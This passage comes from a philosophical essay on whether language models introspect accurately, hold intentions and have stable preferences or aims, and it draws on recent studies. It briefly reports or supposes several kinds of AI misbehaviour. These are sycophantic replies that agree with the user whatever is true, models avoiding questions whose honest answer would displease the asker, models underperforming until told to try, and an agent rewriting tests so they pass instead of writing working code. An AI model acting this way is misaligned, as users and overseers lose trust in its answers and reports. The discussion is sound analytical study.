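Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 was false, since nothing in the traced calculation matched it. This doesn't show that the model didn't mean what it said, because people give false accounts of their own thinking too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people can lack access to the processes behind their decisions. It adds that someone may accurately describe what they considered and still be wrong about why they reached a conclusion. A cashier who gets 95 by a practised feel for numbers might, when asked, sincerely describe the school method. She would be mistaken, but she would mean what she said, and her mistake would cast no doubt on whether she meant ninety-five by "95".

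The cashier knows what carrying is and could do it on paper. A small child who had only overheard the phrase "carried the 1" might repeat it without meaning anything by it. The two differ in how they use the phrase on other occasions, and we can't learn that from a single false report. Most of these experiments also required the model to answer at once, and Juan and colleagues switched off Gemma's written reasoning. If a model writes out a column addition first, the carried 1 is in its own text, and later steps can depend on it.

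The mismatch is more serious if we want to treat the reply as a report on the model's workings. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends causally on that state, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The influence stays inside the model, which doesn't just draw conclusions from its own earlier output.
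- The report comes from a representation of the state itself, and is not a direct translation of the state into words.

The reply about carrying fails the condition of accuracy, and even an accurate reply could fail the others. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because its training included that description. The report of the line length did depend on an internal state, since changing the state changed the answer, but that state did not determine where the model broke the line.

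Training can make self-reports more accurate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose things like flats and refrigerators for 100 imaginary people, each of whom weighted five features differently. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choices not included in that training. This suggests that the gap between what a model does and what it reports depends partly on what it was trained to report. It doesn't show that a model could learn to describe how it adds, because the experiment tested reports of lasting preferences, not of the steps in a single calculation.

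## Whether AI agents have the aims a calculator lacks

Experiments on how well models report their preferences are based on the assumption that models have some. If an AI system does prefer one outcome to another and acts to bring it about, that counts against step 4 of the argument from the calculator, the claim that AI systems, like calculators, are not trying to achieve anything. But some AI systems are much more like calculators than others.

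### Five machines and an obstacle

One way to test whether a machine has an aim is to obstruct it. If it has one, it should change what it does to reach the same result.

| System | What it adds | What happens when something gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | | If nobody can read the display, it shows 5 all the same |
| Thermostat | a target | If someone opens a window, the heating stays on for longer |
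| Chess program | planning | If the opponent defends against one attack, the program searches for another |
| Chatbot | a model of its audience | If the user finds an explanation too hard, the next one is simpler |
| Tool-using agent | persistence over many steps | If a restaurant is full, the agent tries others until it has a table |

The thermostat only just passes, because it has a single response and will go on calling for heat indefinitely if the boiler breaks. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that we can measure it only relative to a reference frame. If they are right, whether a thermostat has agency may depend on the frame we choose.

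A chess program compares many ways to reach its goal before it moves, but it needn't consider what its opponent believes. A tool-using agent often has to consider its audience. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for five people, and the restaurant it emails confirms a table for eight. The agent may write back to correct the number, whereas a calculator doesn't correct a user who misreads its display.

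### Learning what leads to what

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a system is an agent depends on how it came to behave as it does. On this view, a thermostat is not an agent, because its makers built the response in. A program that only plans with a model its programmers supplied is not an agent either, which would seem to exclude a traditional chess program.

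Learning is not enough to give a system aims either. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next. When a program learns a video game from the score, each move changes the input it receives next, and the program has to learn the value of moves that earn no points themselves but lead to points later.

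Butlin explains one method for this, Q-learning. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the program's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

error = *R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the program has learned that opening a door brings 10 points, and *γ* is 0.9. Picking up the key brings no points but makes it possible to open the door. If the estimate for picking up the key is still 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate rises. The program learns to pick up the key because of what this leads to, which makes it an agent on Butlin's account. The calculator that learned from a reward for correct sums would not be an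 agent on this account, since its answer to one sum has no effect on which sum comes next.

In 2022 Butlin also denied that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, their predictions don't change the text they see next, so they can't learn to exploit such effects. But models have since had extensive reinforcement learning in coding environments, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Revealed Preferences*. There a model might open a file, edit it and run some tests, and receive a reward only if the tests pass. Opening the file brings no reward by itself, like picking up the key. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's conditions, and on his view it remains an agent after training stops, because what it learned still explains what it does.

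In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can even act for reasons.

The emphasis on history has an awkward consequence. Engineers could train a second network to copy everything the game-playing program does, by showing it situations paired with the right moves. Butlin holds that the copy would not be an agent, although it would pick up the key just as reliably. The difference hardly matters for predicting what a machine will do.

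### Reasons to deny that models have intentions

Grice's analysis of speaker meaning requires a speaker to intend to tell somebody something, and an agent can act for an end without intending that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even implicit intentions of this kind. They compare a model with Sita, who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita works out which places the names refer to and remembers that the F train from Roosevelt Avenue stops near the university. She says so because she believes it and wants to answer the question, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye count as intending to communicate it.

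A language model, they argue, does nothing like this. It receives code numbers for pieces of text, and the same kind of network could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, so it has no way of knowing that it is processing language. Engineers train it to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. It also selects each token partly at random. Sita might choose between several wordings, but they would all give the same directions, whereas a model's possible next tokens can lead to contradictory answers.

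The point about code numbers seems to apply to brains as well, since nerve cells send much the same pulses whether a signal began in the eye or the ear. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that arguments from training would also lead to false conclusions about people. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it doesn't follow that leaving descendants is all anyone intends. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting the next word.

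Randomness is a better objection, and it suggests a test. If a model has decided what to tell the user, repeated runs should differ in wording but agree in content. If it answers yes on one run and no on the next, there is little reason to think it intended to give either answer.

Stone and Stojnić focus on what chatbots learn to do well. Engineers train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a program that scores possible replies by how much human raters would probably like them. Someone who intends to communicate a particular claim should favour replies that express it, but a reward model might give certain words high scores whatever claim they express. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds, "I think it's P." A sycophantic system might begin with "Yes" either way, replying "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The scores also reflect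 the tastes of raters in general, not the beliefs of the reader, so a reply can score well even if the reader neither understands nor believes it.

Stone and Stojnić also draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that an intention involves commitment. Someone who has decided to take the train stops comparing flights, even though a cheap one might turn up. A system that always picks the option with the highest expected reward has no obvious reason to stick to a decision. Stone and Stojnić doubt that retrieved documents, tools or written reasoning change this, because these constrain the system's choices while the same reward model still determines which text it prefers.

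These arguments show that a high score doesn't guarantee an intention, but they don't rule out that training on scores could produce one. Engineers normally use the reward model only during training, and the chatbot's later behavior depends on the states it has acquired. Similarly, many children first learn to say "thank you" because adults praise them for it, and most eventually mean it.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning, an influential approach in cognitive science, casts doubt on Bratman's claims that people form intentions before they plan and that forming an intention ends their deliberation. If human intentions are less fixed than Bratman thought, chatbots differ less from people in lacking fixed commitments. An agent that writes itself a plan may also have something like a commitment, since the plan stays in its input and can keep guiding its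 later steps.

### Recognising an intention and acting on it

The next words in a text often depend on what its writer was trying to do. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) therefore argued that a system trained to predict text can come to represent writers' communicative intentions, and that these representations can influence the system's own text much as a writer's intentions would. But representing an intention is different from having it, just as a detective can work out a thief's plan without sharing it.

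*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models register what a user wants. Each message ended in the same way, for example by presenting a birdhouse and adding that it now worked. The opening words showed whether the sender wanted recognition or criticism. Kwon used 60 objects and eight wordings of each intention, and trained a simple program to identify the intention from a model's internal state just before it replied. On wordings not used in training, the program's accuracy was 1.00 in all six models, while a program given only the words did no better than chance. When the sender merely implied the wish, by mentioning that the object was a birthday present or was going in a portfolio, accuracy was between 0.87 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 for the program given only the words.

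The models didn't always act on what they had registered. When the sender wanted recognition, three of the six gave it without unrequested feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, while the other three did so 82 to 93 per cent of the time. Kwon then shifted the internal states of the first three along a direction closely tied to the intention, which raised their figures to between 85 and 98 per cent. The method was crude, because in two of the models it also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had asked for. This gap between registering and acting would matter more if, for example, a model judged correctly that an action would be harmful and took it anyway.

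Kwon's experiments concern the listener's half of Grice's analysis. They undermine the idea that a model cannot represent anyone's communicative intentions, but they don't show that it has communicative intentions of its own. To show that, one would look for a state that represents what the reader is supposed to believe and keeps shaping the model's messages until the reader believes it. The agent that corrects the restaurant's mistake behaves as if it had such a state, but it might instead be following a pattern from its training text, in which people who receive a wrong booking usually write back.

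### Whether models have stable preferences

Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that language models represent things but undecided about whether they have desires. They consider *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, and that its inner workings are not directly relevant. Lederman and Mahowald use this view to argue that models have intentions. We explain what people do by their beliefs and desires, but we don't need to explain an apple that way. They think that when a model invents a name for someone and uses it consistently, this is easier to explain by the model's beliefs and intentions than by the details of its program.

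Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a chatbot could have beliefs and desires even though it can only produce text, since a person who could act only by writing would still have them. They are more concerned that a small change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another has no interest in the game. Or perhaps a single lasting aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different behaviour. The second suggestion risks explaining too much, because almost anything a chatbot writes could count as an attempt to please.

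Researchers have tried to measure how stable models' preferences are by giving each option a score, *u*, and using the scores to predict choices. In a common version, the probability of choosing A over B is:

*P*(A over B) = e^(*u*_A) / (e^(*u*_A) + e^(*u*_B))

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a model that has to state its choice in a single token selects that token by exactly this type of rule. That alone doesn't show that the model prefers anything. A bent coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time also fits the formula, with a score for heads about 0.4 higher than the score for tails. The scores become informative when they also predict choices between new pairs of options and don't depend on irrelevant details. Buchanan and Foster find that a model's choices may be coherent about the economic content of the options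 but still depend on how someone presents them.

Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the ones they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Most models chose the shorter job more often for dull tasks, such as converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as writing crossword clues. In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They nearly always preferred questions that invited the kind of abstract reflections they wrote when free to write anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

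If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores for the options can match its choices. On the questions, more capable models had fewer such cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some models, however, strongly favoured options in a certain position. Excluding those models weakened the correlation to −0.60 for the questions and to −0.25 for a set of professional tasks, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance. The preferences of capable models therefore look fairly coherent for the questions, but the evidence for the professional tasks is poor.

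A model can make consistent choices without being motivated by what it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scores to the choices of seven models, and the scores predicted 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which was which. The entries with the preferred prize won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

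When Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to make an effort, the resulting entries won 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best. The consequences in the prompt could also affect them, since their work got worse when the prize was something harmful. But their own rankings made no detectable difference. Such a preference is a weak basis for saying that the models were trying to get what they ranked highly, just as we would have little reason to say that a person was trying to get tea if they always chose it over coffee but would never walk to the kitchen for it.

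Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in the internal states of each of two models that predicted which tasks the model would choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, pushing the state for one task along this direction and the state for another task against it changed the chance of choosing the first from about 1 to about 99 per cent. Pushing along a random direction had no effect. Philosophers who think a desire must be an inner state with the right effects want this kind of evidence.

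It is less clear whose desire it would be. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil character, the same direction ranked harmful tasks above harmless ones instead of below them. Gilg and colleagues tried several characters and found no clear sign that they shared one underlying set of preferences. These results fit the suggestion that different conversations create different agents better than they fit the idea of one lasting aim.

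### Pursuing an end and hoping for it

Pursuing an end means choosing actions because they lead to it. A person can hope for an outcome without acting, as long as it is uncertain and they care how it turns out. For example, someone who has posted a job application may still hope to get the job, even though they can do nothing more about it.

An agent that has emailed a restaurant gives no sign of hoping for a reply, and its language model may not be running while it waits. If the restaurant refuses, the agent will try another, but that shows pursuit of a goal, not hope. Better evidence of hope would be a state that marked outcomes as good or bad when the agent had nothing to choose. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found does respond outside choices, since it also distinguishes true statements from false ones, but that is very different from caring about an outcome. In *Reinforcement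 learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on what it takes for an experience to feel good or bad, Butlin starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as to be obtained or avoided. He treats whether AI systems are conscious at all as a separate question.

Speaker meaning doesn't seem to require hope. A bailiff who has to tell a family to leave by Friday may hope that nobody answers the door. If someone does, the bailiff still means that the family has to leave by Friday and intends that person to understand it. Someone talking to a friend in a coma may hope to be heard without expecting it. If that speaker means something, it is because they choose their words for a listener, real or imagined, and not because they hope. An agent that never hoped for anything could therefore still mean something by "5" if it used the numeral to get someone to understand how many people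 were coming.

### Aims that come from someone else

The agent looks for a table only because a user asked for one. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) uses the term "agent-for" for a system that acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else, rather than for its own goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly describe an "agentic tool", which can pursue goals with some autonomy, though its objectives are still based on how people design and use it.

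An AI agent's aim comes from its user but, once given, doesn't depend on how anyone regards the agent. An agent asked to book a table for dinner will keep looking for one even if the user forgets about the dinner, and nobody has to interpret its emails as attempts to book it. The meaning of a shopping list, by contrast, depends on the people who write and read it. A hammer's purpose is derived in the same way. It is for driving nails because people make and use it for that, and it can't drive nails by itself. People also get aims from others. A courier who looks for an address because a customer wants a parcel delivered there is still trying to find it.

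One could object that the courier's aim belongs to the courier because it serves other things the courier cares about, such as being paid, and that an agent has nothing comparable. That may well be a reason to deny that the agent wants the table, but it doesn't show that the agent isn't pursuing it.

Butlin argues that some histories of learning also give a whole system goals, by which it can succeed or fail. An agent may then have a lasting goal from its training as well as a temporary one from its user, and the two can conflict. For example, an agent trained with rewards only for passing tests might rewrite the tests instead of writing the working program its user wants, much as the rewarded calculator might jam its checking circuit.

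Even an agent that reliably served its user would need a definite idea of what the user wanted. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge the value of flights, apartments and hotels to people who had described their preferences in words. No single set of values could reproduce a model's judgements. An agent that relied on these judgements would pursue some aim on each occasion, but perhaps not the same aim throughout.

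Step 4 is therefore false of some agents if trying to achieve something means choosing actions for their results. It may still be true of them if trying requires caring about the results. We have much less reason to attribute an aim to a chatbot that answers a sum in one step than to an agent that writes back when a restaurant has booked 8 people instead of 5.
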